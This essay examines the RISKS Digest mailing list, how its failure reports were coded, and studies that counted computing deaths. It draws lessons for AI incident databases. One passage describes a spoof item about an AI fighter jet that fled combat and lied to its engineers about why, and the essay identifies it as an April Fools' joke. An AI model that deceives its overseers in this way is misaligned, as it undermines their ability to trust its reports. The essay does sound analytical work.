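# Recurring Failures in Four Decades of Public Computing-Risk Reports, and What They Imply for AI Incident Databases

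## RISKS, AI incident databases and the question of recurrence

The RISKS Digest was a mailing list about computer systems that had harmed people or might harm them. Its readers called it RISKS, or comp.risks, its name on the Usenet discussion network. Peter G. Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI in Menlo Park, California, sent out the first issue on 1 August 1985 and moderated the list until April 2026, a month before he died. Readers mailed in first-hand reports, newspaper stories and arguments. Neumann chose which to publish, added his comments in square brackets, and sent them out in numbered issues.

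Since about 2018, several groups have started collecting reports of AI failures, hoping that developers who can look up past failures will avoid repeating them. RISKS has collected such reports for computing in general for forty years, so its history is evidence on whether that hope is reasonable. Some kinds of failure that its contributors described in the 1980s still happen. Others became rare, which supports the hope only if publicity helped reduce them.

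### How RISKS began

RISKS grew out of a column of computer mishaps in the newsletter *Software Engineering Notes*, according to Eugene Spafford and Simson Garfinkel in Communications of the ACM's *In Memoriam* (2026). Neumann founded the newsletter in 1976 for the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, and edited it for 19 years.

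ACM's leaders pushed for something more public. The ACM Council had debated for some time its role in voicing real-world concerns about computers, and it passed a resolution on 8 October 1984. A few months later, ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, published a letter about people's "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers", a phrase recalled in *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion marking the list's thirtieth anniversary. According to Neumann's *Annual Report Relating to the ACM Risks Forum* (2024), Goldberg then asked for the forum.

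The first issue opened with the Council's resolution, according to the contents list in *RISKS-1.46* (Neumann, 1986). Next came an agenda and a list of known incidents from the newsletter. That list later grew into Neumann's Illustrative Risks index. Much of the rest concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, and the software engineer David Parnas, who had resigned from one of its advisory panels. Neumann defined the scope of RISKS broadly. It would cover whether computer systems could meet critical requirements for "human safety, reliability, fault tolerance, security, privacy, integrity, and guaranteed service", and would include better ways of building systems as well as complaints about existing ones.

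*RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), published four weeks after the first issue, opened with stories from the August newspapers. A chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant had injured 135 people. The plant's computer program did not yet recognise the chemical, aldicarb oxime, and the operator misread its results as a sign of methyl isocyanate, the gas that had escaped at Bhopal. A backup computer had failed 25 minutes before a space shuttle launch. A judge had awarded $1.25 million to the families of three lobstermen who died in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to predict, because its parent agency had left a weather buoy broken for three months. The buoy story is barely about computers, and a reader, Bob Carter, had already complained that the first issue covered too much and said he wanted serious hardware and software failures. Neumann replied that he did not intend to write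 everything himself and looked forward to Carter's help.

Another reader, Scott Rose, pointed out that nobody had sent RISKS the *New York Times* coverage of a cut cable in Aurora, Illinois. The cable carried radar data to the regional air traffic control centre. The backup arrangements did not cope, and aircraft had several close calls. Rose suspected that each reader had assumed a dozen others would send the story in. In the same issue, Art Smith asked who should take the blame when an AI program for doctors contributes to a wrong diagnosis: the doctor, the program's authors or the company that sold it.

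Anyone could join the list or write for it. Its readership is uncertain. Spafford and Garfinkel call it one of the most widely read mailing lists on the internet at its peak, while Neumann described the readership in 2024 as "considerable, but not easy to estimate". It is even harder to know what readers did with it. One contributor to the *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* discussion had used RISKS cases in arguments for years, and found that good examples almost, but not quite, persuade people to think ahead. Another, after an afternoon in the archive, asked the responsible people at their own company about disaster recovery and was told, "Can't happen here, so not worth thinking about it." None of those colleagues had heard of RISKS. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, but the second shows that published reports may not reach the people responsible for preventing similar failures.

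In July 1990, Neumann started a one-page column called "Inside Risks" on the inside back page of *Communications of the ACM*, at the urging of Peter Denning, then the magazine's editor, and others. The column brought the material to ACM members who had never subscribed to the list. It ran for 216 consecutive months, until June 2008, and afterwards appeared about three times a year. In an early column, Jonathan Jacky wrote that RISKS had plenty of annoying errors, expensive breakdowns, privacy abuses and security breaches, but very few documented deaths or serious injuries that could be attributed with certainty to a computer's design. The exception was a radiation therapy machine that hurt patients in a series of accidents between 1985 and 1987.

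### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, searchable collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or came close to it. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, launched it in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted practitioners to "discover and learn from the mistakes of the past". In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of them. The collection began with about 1,000 reports and had more than 3,300 when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. A second large collection, AIAAIC, covers similar ground, and both draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights*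 (2025). McGregor modeled the AIID on aviation's accident records and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software security flaw a number. Neither McGregor's paper nor the launch statement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, mentions RISKS, although Neumann had set out with much the same aim 35 years earlier. The omission matters because RISKS gave computing a collective memory, or at least a public one. If practitioners repeated their mistakes anyway, a missing memory cannot fully explain why.

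### Faults, failures and incidents

Some terms need defining before anyone can say what recurred. Suppose a company updates its payroll system, and the new version counts hours worked after midnight as zero. That defect is a *fault*. Faults can be in a system's design, code, hardware or operation, and may have no effect for months. The first time somebody works a night shift, the system calculates the wrong wage. That event is a *failure*, because the system has not done what its users or the public need it to do. If forty people are then underpaid, the company has an *incident*, an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. If a clerk corrects the totals before the bank transfer, it is still an incident, but of the milder kind known as a *near miss*, in which harm was possible but did not occur.

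Fields define "incident" differently. In aviation, an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, and an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), AIID uses "incident" more broadly, to cover both harm and near harm.

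A *failure class* is a group of failures that share a mechanism, whatever the industry. The payroll case is in the same class as a hospital system that miscalculates doses after an update, if nobody in either place compared the new version's results with the old one's. AIID uses the related term "variant" for an event that resembles an earlier incident in its causes, its harms and the type of system. A failure class is looser, since only the mechanism has to match.

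Whether a failure counts as a recurrence can depend on how broadly its class is defined, which is partly a matter of choice. If the class is "software errors", every software error after the first is a recurrence, but a class as narrow as "midnight errors in version 4.2 of this payroll program" is unlikely ever to have a second member. A sensible rule is to make the class about as broad as the remedy, so that one known precaution would have prevented most of the failures in it.

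*Exposure* is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened, such as the number of pay runs, flights, miles, or conversations with a chatbot. In aviation, for example, McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. If people were flying ten times as many miles a year by the end of that period, yearly deaths would have fallen only about eightfold, and someone reading crash reports would have seen much less improvement in safety than there was.

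### When a failure counts as recurring, and when a class counts as fixed

A failure is a *recurrence* if its class and a remedy for it were both public beforehand. For the payroll company, the remedy might be to run the new version on last month's hours and compare the totals before paying anyone. If earlier cases and that precaution were already in print, the underpayment is a recurrence. If the class was known but nobody had a remedy, a repeat shows that the problem is hard rather than that people failed to learn.

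What counts as a remedy is sometimes debatable. In one of AIID's early cases, translation software rendered a social media post saying "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested the man who wrote it. McGregor noted in 2020 that no technique could reliably prevent such errors, but that a clear "machine translation" label would reduce the risk. So a second mistranslation alone would not count as a recurrence, but a second arrest would, because a known precaution could have averted it.

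Telling people to be careful is hardly a way to prevent recurrence. Nicholas Spies recalled in *RISKS-1.2* that after the launch of the space probe Mariner 1 failed, supposedly because of a period in place of a comma, the computer maker Burroughs sent all its employees a memo urging them to take care. The memo's closing line, about small details, contained a spelling mistake.

A class is *fixed* if its rate against exposure fell, and stayed low, because of an identifiable remedy. This is a harder thing to show, since the record contains reported failures and the test concerns all of them. The two are related simply:

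reported failures per unit of use = actual failures per unit of use × share of failures that people report

In an invented example, people report 50 payroll failures of our class in a million pay runs one year, and 60 in three million runs ten years later. The count has risen, but the reported rate has fallen from 50 per million to 20, which looks like a success. But if people reported half of all such failures in the first year and only a fifth in the later one, the true figures are 100 failures in one million runs and 300 in three million. The true rate is unchanged, and the reported rate fell only because people lost interest in reporting.

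People lose interest in repeated failures, so a publication that favours novelty will tend to undercount them. Neumann attributed producing fewer "Inside Risks" columns than he expected to his health, other work and a shortage of new risks apart from AI and misinformation. He also said he was "trying to avoid too much repetition", which is reasonable for an editor. Undercounting is most extreme when a publication ends. The archive called *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* holds no issue after 12 April 2026, but the absence of later reports is not evidence that computers have become safe.

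Even a real fall in the failure rate needs an explanation. Payroll failures might decline because companies test their updates, or because they update less often. Only testing counts as a fix here, and the evidence that it caused the decline is stronger when failures drop first in the places that adopted it first. A fixed class of failure can still recur occasionally, such as when someone skips the test.

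### Neumann's verdict

In *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks*, a 2008 essay for the fiftieth year of Communications of the ACM, Neumann concluded that the problems were "as great today" as when the effort to expose and eliminate them began. He blamed growing complexity, worldwide dependence on computers and the internet, more critical uses, and the ease with which attackers could do damage, and he thought the field was falling further behind. In 2024 he said that many of the risks in his 1995 book were still around and had "increased in frequency and impact".

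Neumann had read more of these reports than anyone, so his judgement deserves weight, but it is not a count. By 2008 he had grown reluctant to keep his own index of cases up to date because there were so many. He also began the same essay by listing real advances, including stronger cryptography and better tools for finding errors in code. Most of the causes he named are increases in exposure or in what is at stake, which could keep total harm steady or raise it even as each system became safer to use.

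A list of failures alone is not enough to settle that, because it leaves out everything that worked. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, raised a version of this objection within weeks of the first issue. In *The risks of not using some technology*, McCarthy (1985) argued that the dangers of doing without computers are real but take imagination to see, and that journalists, who "tend to run in intellectual mobs", bias the discussion for everyone.

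The verdict contains two claims, and they are not equally well supported. The first, that known failures keep happening, looks strong for Neumann's example, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. Multics, an operating system he helped to design in the 1960s, made one common form of the flaw impossible, according to the obituary in Communications of the ACM. Yet in December 2003 Lauren Weinstein wrote, in a column that appears in SRI's *CACM Inside Risks*, that serious attempts to limit buffer overflows across whole systems had begun only recently. The second claim is that the problems as a whole are as great as they were in 1985. This may well be true of total harm, but nothing in the essay shows that a given hour of computer use is as dangerous as before. Testing that requires rates for particular classes of failure and some idea of which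 failures reached the list.

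## How RISKS reports were collected and coded

A failure appeared in RISKS only if someone sent in a report and Neumann chose to publish it. In a typical case from 2003, a reader named Steven Tepper sent in a report that a hospital computer had changed patients' status from discharged to deceased. Neumann published it on 12 February in RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 22.55* (2003), which is volume 22, issue 55, and included more on the hospital in the next issue, six days later. He later summarized the case in one line of his index, which says that a mapping error in a database conversion caused the computer to list 8,500 discharged patients as dead and to notify insurance companies and the Social Security Administration. He began the line with the letters "fe", which stand for a design flaw and a botched upgrade.

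### What happened to a submission

The rules in RISKS Forum's *RISKS Info* (2017) made contributors responsible for accuracy. Neumann fixed spelling and some grammar, refused anonymous mail, and normally tried to correct substantive errors in a later issue. He generally put controversial items through an internal review or rejected them outright. He did not usually tell contributors his decision, and he advised anyone who felt neglected to write again because he might have missed the message.

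RISKS did not publish the rejected items, so nobody can work out what share of submissions Neumann printed or whether that share changed over the years. A count of RISKS items over time therefore partly reflects his choices about what to print.

Readers often corrected the original report. One early entry in the index describes a control system dropping boulders from an 80-foot conveyor, with a note that someone later suggested it was two wheelbarrowfuls of gravel. Another describes an elevator in Houston carrying its occupant down into floodwater during Tropical Storm Allison. Neumann added that this was apparently not quite right, and that the victim had drowned after walking down to the garage.

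Archived issues normally stayed as they were, though, even when a later issue corrected them. The issue with the hospital story also had an item about Boston's Big Dig, a highway project $1 billion over budget, and a correction followed in the next issue. Anyone who opens the earlier issue today will normally find the uncorrected version. The index entry lists both issues, so a reader who starts there at least learns that there was a correction.

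### The index and its symbols

The index in Neumann (2015), *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, had grown to 39 categories. Some categories are industries, such as space, ships and commercial aviation. Others are kinds of loss or technology, and one covers chess and another April Fools' jokes. Neumann marked an entry with "@" if he had also listed it in another category. Each entry has a string of symbols, a summary, usually one line long, and a pointer to the issue of RISKS or *Software Engineering Notes* where the full item appeared.

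Neumann printed the symbols as a single list. Six of them mostly describe harm and eight mostly describe causes.

| Symbol | Meaning | An entry that has it |
|---|---|---|
| ! | Loss of life | A malfunctioning Kawasaki robot killed a Japanese mechanic (!m) |
| * | Possible danger to life or safety | Short circuits opened a Seattle drawbridge in rush hour, without warning (*m) |
| $ | Loss of money or other resources | Codelco lost $207 million on an instruction mistyped as "buy" (\$h) |
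| V | Failure of a system to survive attack, malfunction or other adversity | A broken water line closed a 911 centre and police department in Durham, North Carolina (Vm) |
| S | Security, integrity or misuse problem | An insider stole 6,000 AIDS records from a Miami hospital (SHI) |
| P | Abuse of privacy or rights | An auction sold confidential medical records (P) |
| H | Intentional misuse by people | A judge threw out red-light camera tickets because the contractor gained from issuing more (\$H) |
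| h | Accidental misuse or other inadvertence | A typing error left a British woman overdrawn by £121 billion (\$h) |
| d | Problem in developing the system | Britain paid £7.3 million for a system it scrapped (\$d) |
| e | Improper upgrade or maintenance | A maintenance mistake took down 1,529 Bank of America cash machines (Ve) |
| r | Wrong requirements or overall concept | Engineers used the wrong model for the Hartford Civic Center roof, which collapsed (*rh) |
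| f | Flaw in design or implementation | A hospital's delivery robot blocked the exit from an elevator (f) |
| i | Confusion where people and system meet, or bad documentation | Keyboard layouts that are almost identical (i) |
| m | Hardware malfunction, including from the physical environment | A disk crash destroyed police photographs (Vm) |

A few more symbols cover insiders (I), outsiders (O), weak access control (A), electronic interference (M), beneficial uses (+) and events that Neumann attributed to animals (a). He used the animal code for a case in which a turtle got tangled in a discarded emergency beacon and set off a massive Coast Guard search.

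Neumann used question marks and slashes where he was unsure. For example, he coded a sewage release into Massachusetts Bay as "(f/m/h?)" because he did not know whether the cause was a design flaw, a hardware malfunction or a human slip. Anyone counting causes has to decide how to treat such entries.

A more serious problem for counting is that the same event can appear twice with different codes. When an online chat with the Dutch royal family failed, Neumann entered it twice from the same issue of RISKS. One entry is coded "Vf(SH?)", a survivability problem from a design flaw, possibly with deliberate misuse. The other is coded "SV", which does not include a design flaw. A propane company's trouble with a database conversion also seems to appear twice from that issue, once as "he" and once as "e". The definitions are only a line or two long, so even a careful editor could code the same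 event differently on different days, and anyone tallying the letters would count both entries.

Harm is also coded inconsistently. The entry for the hospital that reported 8,500 living people as dead has no harm symbol, although the hospital's computer had passed the error to their insurers. By contrast, Neumann noted that "startlingly many cases" fit the symbol V, and many other entries could have had it but do not. Most entries can be dated only by issue number, and no entry format includes exposure, so the index cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

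### Early AI cases

The category "Robots and Artificial Intelligence" has 27 entries, and nearly all of them are about robots. The Kawasaki case is followed by at least four more robot-related deaths in Japan, possibly nineteen, of which six are listed as possibly caused by stray electromagnetic interference. A robotic die-casting machine killed a man in Michigan. A tunnel-digging robot went off course and left a hole that cost $600,000 to fill. A robotic car park trapped hundreds of cars for days because its software licence had expired.

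Only one entry in the category uses the term "AI", and it is false. It describes a Chinese "AI" computer that electrocuted its builder. Neumann marked it "[bogus]" and noted its source, the *Weekly World News*, a tabloid known for invented stories. A second tabloid story, about a computer that electrocuted a chess player who had beaten it, has the same mark.

Neumann coded the robots in these cases like any other machinery. He marked most of the deaths "!m", for a fatal hardware malfunction. When a surgeon operating a da Vinci surgical robot from a screen accidentally cut a patient's aorta and the patient died, Neumann wrote "(f?)(h?)(i?)", leaving open whether the robot's design, the surgeon or the controls between them had been at fault. None of the symbols covers a system that works as designed but gives a wrong answer because of what it learned from data. A coder would have to put that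 under f, along with ordinary bugs.

The category is also loosely defined. It includes a tourist balloon stuck over Baltimore, but an automated guided vehicle that killed a worker at the aluminium company ALCOA is under "Other Control-System Problems". Someone looking for precursors to today's self-driving car accidents would have to search both categories.

### Two lost archives and no code for the reason

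In May 2002 RISKS reported that a disk crash had destroyed the online police photographs of Macomb County, Michigan, which had "no backup other than some hardcopy photos". In March 2003 it reported that an upgrade had erased 50,000 court records in Idaho, with "no viable backup". The archive's listings date the two issues a little over nine months apart (*RISKS Forum*, 2002; *RISKS Forum*, 2003).

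Neumann coded Macomb as "Vm" and Idaho as "Vhie". The only letter they share is V, which they also share with a water leak in Durham. Anyone who sorts the index by cause will find Macomb among the hardware malfunctions, and Idaho among accidental misuse, confusing interfaces and bad upgrades. Yet the same precaution, a working copy kept somewhere else, would have saved both sets of records. By the test of making a class about as broad as its remedy, they are in one failure class. Idaho also counts as a recurrence, since the Macomb case was in print and keeping backups was hardly a new idea. (The word "viable" may mean that Idaho had a backup that did not work, in which case the remedy is to practise restoring from it as well.)

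The codes miss this because they describe what triggered a failure, such as a crashed disk or a botched upgrade, and not which safeguard was absent. Disks will always crash and people will always make mistakes during upgrades, so the absent safeguard is usually what somebody could have changed. Neumann may have seen the similarity, because he put the two entries next to each other, but a tally of his symbols would not show it.

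Text search helps only somewhat. A search for "backup" finds both cases, but it also finds a 1997 failure of a national card-payment system whose "backup procedures" were for redistributing work after a processor failed. It misses a San Jose library that lost two weeks of records, because the summary does not use the word. Finding the whole class requires reading the entries, and preferably the reports behind them, as researchers who coded RISKS for themselves had to do.

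### Norman's objection

Errors and gaps in the reports limit how accurate the codes can be. Around 1990 Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Communications of the ACM* that RISKS was valuable but its items were "not sufficiently precise or authoritative" to advance the profession. Many came from the press, whose reports are incomplete, usually appear before anyone has gathered all the relevant information, and have their own biases.

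Norman's main example was Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988. According to *Science* magazine, a controller left one letter out of a series of commands, and by "malignant bad luck" the omission triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the craft began to tumble. Norman asked why this was bad luck and not bad design. If radio noise had corrupted the command, engineers would have blamed the designers for not protecting against it. People make slips about as predictably as radio links pick up noise, so he thought designers should plan for both. He also wanted the profession to stop using the term "human error".

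Some entries in the index support his point. A teacher once received $7.9 million for an 18-minute job because someone entered an employee number in the hourly-wage field. Neumann's summary mentions that the payroll fail-safes "didn't work", but the only cause code is h, for accidental human misuse. The entry should also have an f, because the payroll system let the payment through. Incidents attributed to user error in news stories tend to be coded that way in the index too.

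The RISKS Forum still relied on the press in its last regular issue, *Risks Digest 34.91* (2026). Twelve of the issue's 14 items are excerpts, summaries or links from news outlets, and five of those 12 came through ACM's own news service.

In return, RISKS offered speed and a much wider range of incidents than any investigator covered. When Garfinkel profiled Neumann for *Wired* in 1993, in *The Dean of Disaster*, issues were coming out two to four times a week, whereas a proper accident investigation can take a year or more. Readers wrote in about space missions scrubbed because of typing errors and the dangers of remote-control garage-door openers. Many contributors were well-known computer scientists, and Dorothy Denning, then chair of computer science at Georgetown University, told Garfinkel that the discussion "doesn't just run wild and rampant".

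RISKS could also follow a story after newspapers had stopped covering it. In 1989 it reported an elevator death in Ottawa, then a second death from the same faulty interlock, which nobody had fixed after the first. A later issue discussed the failure to fix a known problem, and readers noted a third death more than a decade afterwards. All of these reports are in open archives at Newcastle University and elsewhere, and RISKS let anyone reuse its material with credit, so a researcher who distrusts Neumann's coding can recode the items.

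Norman preferred the model of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots and others describe their own mistakes in confidence and staff check the accounts. RISKS had no staff to check reports, so its ban on anonymous mail was sensible, but the ban probably kept away the people who had made the mistakes and so knew most about the failures. Neumann wrote in the index that he knew of other cases that had never become public.

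Norman's objection weakens some uses of RISKS more than others. A newspaper story is usually enough to establish that Idaho lost its court records and had no working backup. It is much weaker evidence of why nobody had tested the backup or whether the upgrade procedure made the mistake more likely, which an engineer would need to know.

### One editor

Neumann annotated each of 3,195 issues, according to a *New York Times* obituary that Goodfellow (2026) forwarded to an internet history mailing list in *Peter G. Neumann, Who Warned of Computer Security Risks, Dies at 93*. An ACM committee helped him with the "Inside Risks" columns, and SRI's page for the columns includes thanks to the committee's members for their "diligent oversight". The digest's rules included a warning to contributors that the moderator had extremely little time.

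The index fell behind first. Its main file is dated 20 January 2015, and according to a note at the top, many recent cases are missing because upkeep had become "increasingly labor intensive". A promise of updates at least quarterly remains further down. At that date, the Macomb and Idaho entries were more than eleven years old but still in a category called "Recent yet-to-be-merged items". Since updates stopped, the index has not listed new reports together with their corrections, and it has nothing on chatbots or the other AI systems that spread after 2015.

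The digest thinned out later. *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* holds 87 messages for 2020 and 23 for 2025.

Neumann had marked the contents of the 12 April 2026 issue "BACKLOGGED", and the issue looks hurried, with one item missing from the table of contents. Near the top, a reader forwards a BBC report that at least a hundred robotaxis had stopped in traffic in Wuhan, and wonders whether it is an April Fools' joke. The report was real, but the next item, about an AI-controlled fighter jet that fled from combat and then gave its engineers a false account of why, is almost certainly a joke. It is dated 1 April, the manufacturer is "Avril Systèmes" (*avril* is French for April), and the expert, Dr. S. Calvin, shares a name with the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories. Neumann had once marked such jokes "[bogus]", but he commented on neither item here. A program collecting AI incidents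 from the archive might well file the spoof as a case of deception, though a person would probably spot it.

Neumann died on 16 May 2026, according to the list's owners, or on 17 May, according to Spafford and Garfinkel's obituary in *Software Engineering Notes*. Some readers learned of it by chance. Kevin (2026), in *Risks Digest*, saw the news on Usenet and wrote to a system-safety mailing list on 17 June that the digest's future was unknown. The owners did not tell subscribers until 25 August, when they apologized for the delay and wrote that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was exploring "possible paths forward". As of 10 September, the archive held nothing newer than that notice.

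## What studies found when they counted the reports

Four main studies have counted public reports of computer failures. Two used Neumann's collection, and two searched news archives directly, which yielded far more cases but much less information about each one. None measured exposure, so none can show whether an hour of computer use became safer or more dangerous. Even so, one claimed in its conclusion that the consequences of software failures had become more severe.

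### MacKenzie's list of deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to list every accidental death worldwide, up to the end of 1992, in which a computer had played an important part. He first published the study as an article in 1994, then included it in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He read every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, which also carried items from RISKS, and checked his cases against Neumann's indexes. Wherever he could, he then found the report of an official inquiry or an independent investigation. He chose deaths because newspapers cover them better than injuries and a death often leads to an inquiry.

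MacKenzie had to judge which deaths to include. He counted a death even if the computer was only one of the causes, or if it worked properly but people misread it or trusted it too much. He left out the failure of the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system in late 1992, because the coroners seemed to think that faster ambulances would not have saved the patients who died.

His total was 1,075, plus an uncertain number from a hospital in North Staffordshire, England. Staff had always adjusted certain radiation doses by hand to allow for the shorter distance between the machine and the patient's skin. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that made the same adjustment. Nobody realised this, so staff kept making it by hand as well, and about 1,000 cancer patients received too little radiation before the hospital found the error in 1991. Many would have died anyway, and clinicians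 judged that the error had probably killed tens of people rather than hundreds.

MacKenzie sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause. Physical causes, nearly all of them radio or other electromagnetic interference, accounted for 48 deaths, and software errors for 30. Problems in the interaction between people and computers accounted for 988, plus the "tens" of deaths at the hospital. He had too little information to classify the other nine.

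Three incidents account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths, and all three are in the interaction category. An airliner on a sightseeing trip crashed in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269, and an American warship shot down an Iranian one in 1988, killing 290. Without these incidents, the interaction category falls to 172 deaths plus the hospital's "tens", which is still more than twice the physical and software deaths combined. The ratio of interaction deaths to software deaths drops from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

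The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. Of the 30 software deaths, 28 were American soldiers killed by an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The clock calculation in their Patriot air defence system became less accurate the longer the system ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army already knew about the problem and had warned users about "very long run times", but it did not treat the matter as urgent, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

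MacKenzie put the 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people, in the interaction category instead. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The cockpit showed both settings as two-digit numbers. The display has since been redesigned to show the descent speed with four digits, which suggests that a coder could fairly have attributed the crash to a design flaw. MacKenzie thought a more modest conclusion was reasonably robust, namely that technical failure alone had seldom killed anyone.

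He gave the overall total as 1,100 ± 1,000. The range is his judgement of what stricter definitions would remove and what better reporting would add, not a statistical margin of error. The total would fall much below 100 only under definitions he considered bizarre. It would rise by much more than 1,000 only if he had misclassified, or Neumann's contributors had missed, a disaster with several hundred deaths, which he thought unlikely.

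MacKenzie also checked what his main source had missed, which is rare in this kind of work. He suspected that single deaths in factories would get little coverage, so he asked robot manufacturers and Britain's workplace safety regulator about them. The newsletter had covered robot deaths well, and if anything included too many, but it had missed most deaths from other automated machinery, such as hoists and log saws. Both kinds of accident usually killed one person on an employer's premises, but journalists found robots more interesting. He counted 22 deaths from automated industrial equipment other than robots, but he had systematic figures only from Britain and France and believed the true number was considerably higher.

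### Infrastructure failures in RISKS

In *Identification of sources of failures and their propagation in critical infrastructures*, Rahman, Beznosov and Marti (2009) studied how failures spread, using 347 RISKS cases from 1994 to 2005 in which trouble in communications or information technology disrupted other essential services, or the reverse. For each case they looked at where the failure started, how far it reached, how long it lasted, whether it affected public safety and which services it passed through. An example from before the sample period is the cut cable at Aurora, Illinois, which deprived air traffic controllers of radar data.

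*Assessment of Interdependencies between Communication and Information Technology Infrastructure* (2006) presented a method for collecting and categorizing the reports. The resulting database was meant to provide realistic test scenarios for simulations of large disasters, according to the description of the preprint *Identification of Sources of Failures and Their Propagation in Critical Infrastructures* (2006).

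RISKS is well suited to that purpose, because a scenario in which a telephone failure stops ambulances is realistic if something like it has happened once. Someone deciding how much to spend on backup telephone lines would also need to know how often such failures happen, and they could not estimate that from 347 cases. Those cases average about 29 a year and come from every country and industry that RISKS readers happened to write about.

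### From 386,381 articles to 15,000 deaths

For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (2014), Ko, Dosono and Duriseti worked on a much larger scale. They searched three news archives for English-language articles published between January 1980 and July 2012. The sources ranged from large newspapers to small trade magazines.

They first tested eight possible search terms by reading 260 articles that contained each one. "Glitch" referred to software in 60% of its articles, but "bug" did so in only 11%, because most of the others were about insects and illness. They therefore searched for "glitch" alone. In the one archive where they could estimate totals, "glitch" led to about 30,000 articles on software problems, and the other seven words led to roughly 49,000, some of which also contained "glitch". Using only "glitch" reduced the number of irrelevant articles but probably missed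 a large share of the relevant ones. They acknowledged that it may have missed security and privacy problems in particular, since journalists seldom call those glitches.

The search found 386,381 articles. Many covered the same event, so a program grouped articles that used similar words and appeared within a week of each other, which produced 58,577 stories. The researchers spent about 1,000 hours reading and coding 6,705 of the stories. Of these, 3,977 were about software problems, and 47 of those reported at least one death.

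The 47 stories reported at least 1,691 deaths in total. To estimate deaths across the whole collection, Ko and colleagues assumed that 59% of all 58,577 stories were about software, as in their sample, which gives about 35,000. They then scaled up:

1,691 deaths × 35,000 / 3,977 ≈ 15,000 deaths

That is about 40 a month over 32 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is fragile.

A few crashes dominate the estimate. The median story reported eight deaths and the largest reported 270. Each coded death counts as 8.8 deaths in the estimate, so the largest story contributes nearly 2,400 of the 15,000. One more or one fewer crash of that size in the sample would change the total by about 16%. This multiplier also magnifies any error in attributing deaths to software. The researchers cite a *Los Angeles Times* report of 102 deaths linked to a Toyota braking problem "and other problems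 with sudden acceleration". If they used that figure, it accounts for about 900 of the estimated deaths, although software may not have caused all 102.

The choice of stories is a more serious problem. Ko and colleagues coded every story with six or more articles, but only a random sample of the smaller ones. A crash that kills 200 people will usually get more than five articles, even if only some of its coverage mentions a glitch. Most such crashes were therefore probably in the sample already, with few left among the uncoded stories for the multiplication to represent.

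The correct method is to count the large stories once and scale up only the small ones. Ko and colleagues did not report how the deaths were divided between large and small stories, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,977 software stories were large and reported 1,500 of the deaths. The other 1,977 would have reported 191 deaths and would represent about 33,000 small stories. Scaling up the 191 deaths gives about 3,200, and adding the 1,500 gives about 4,700, less than a third of the published estimate. If more of the deaths were in small stories, the result would be closer to 15,000.

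Although the true number of deaths could be lower than 15,000, it could also be higher, because the search missed articles in other languages, articles without the word "glitch" and deaths that no journalist connected with software.

The three researchers coded harm well. In the last round of reliability checks, they agreed perfectly on which stories reported deaths and injuries, but less well on which reported delays. They did not code technical causes, on the grounds that journalists tend to speculate about them.

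### Why North American stories declined

Ko and colleagues found that stories about software problems peaked in 2000 and then declined. Nearly all of the decline was in North America, where the number fell from several hundred a month to about 100. Stories from most other regions became more common over the whole period.

The peak is partly an artefact of what they counted, which included defects that people feared as well as ones that caused trouble. Organizations mostly repaired the year 2000 date problem in time, yet it produced more than 17,000 articles in its aftermath alone. But the decline continued for years after that.

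They suggested several explanations. Software may have improved, since testing had matured most in North America and Europe. Journalists may have lost interest once everybody had experienced computer failures, in which case reports could be rising in Asia, India and Africa because such failures were still new there. Newspapers also had smaller budgets. Organizations may have become better at hiding their failures, especially private ones with no duty to announce them.

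The researchers tested the budget explanation by looking at four of the largest news organizations. Stories about software problems declined at the Associated Press, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, but rose at McClatchy. The researchers took this as a sign that even well-resourced newsrooms were covering fewer problems. The pattern does not rule out budget cuts, because large newsrooms can lose reporters too.

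News stories alone cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict fewer stories. A researcher would need a list of failures from some other source, such as records that a regulator required operators to keep, and would then look up how many of those failures became news each year. The explanations make different predictions about such data:

| Explanation | Recorded failures per unit of use | Share of recorded failures that became news | News about mechanical breakdowns |
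|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Bored journalists | Steady | Falls, starting with minor failures | Steady |
| Thinner newsrooms | Steady | Falls, most where papers cut staff | Falls |
| Better concealment | Steady | Falls, most where no law requires disclosure | Steady |

Several of these could be true at once, so the data would have to show how much each contributed. The records would also have to be hard for operators to falsify, or operators who hid failures would appear to have better software.

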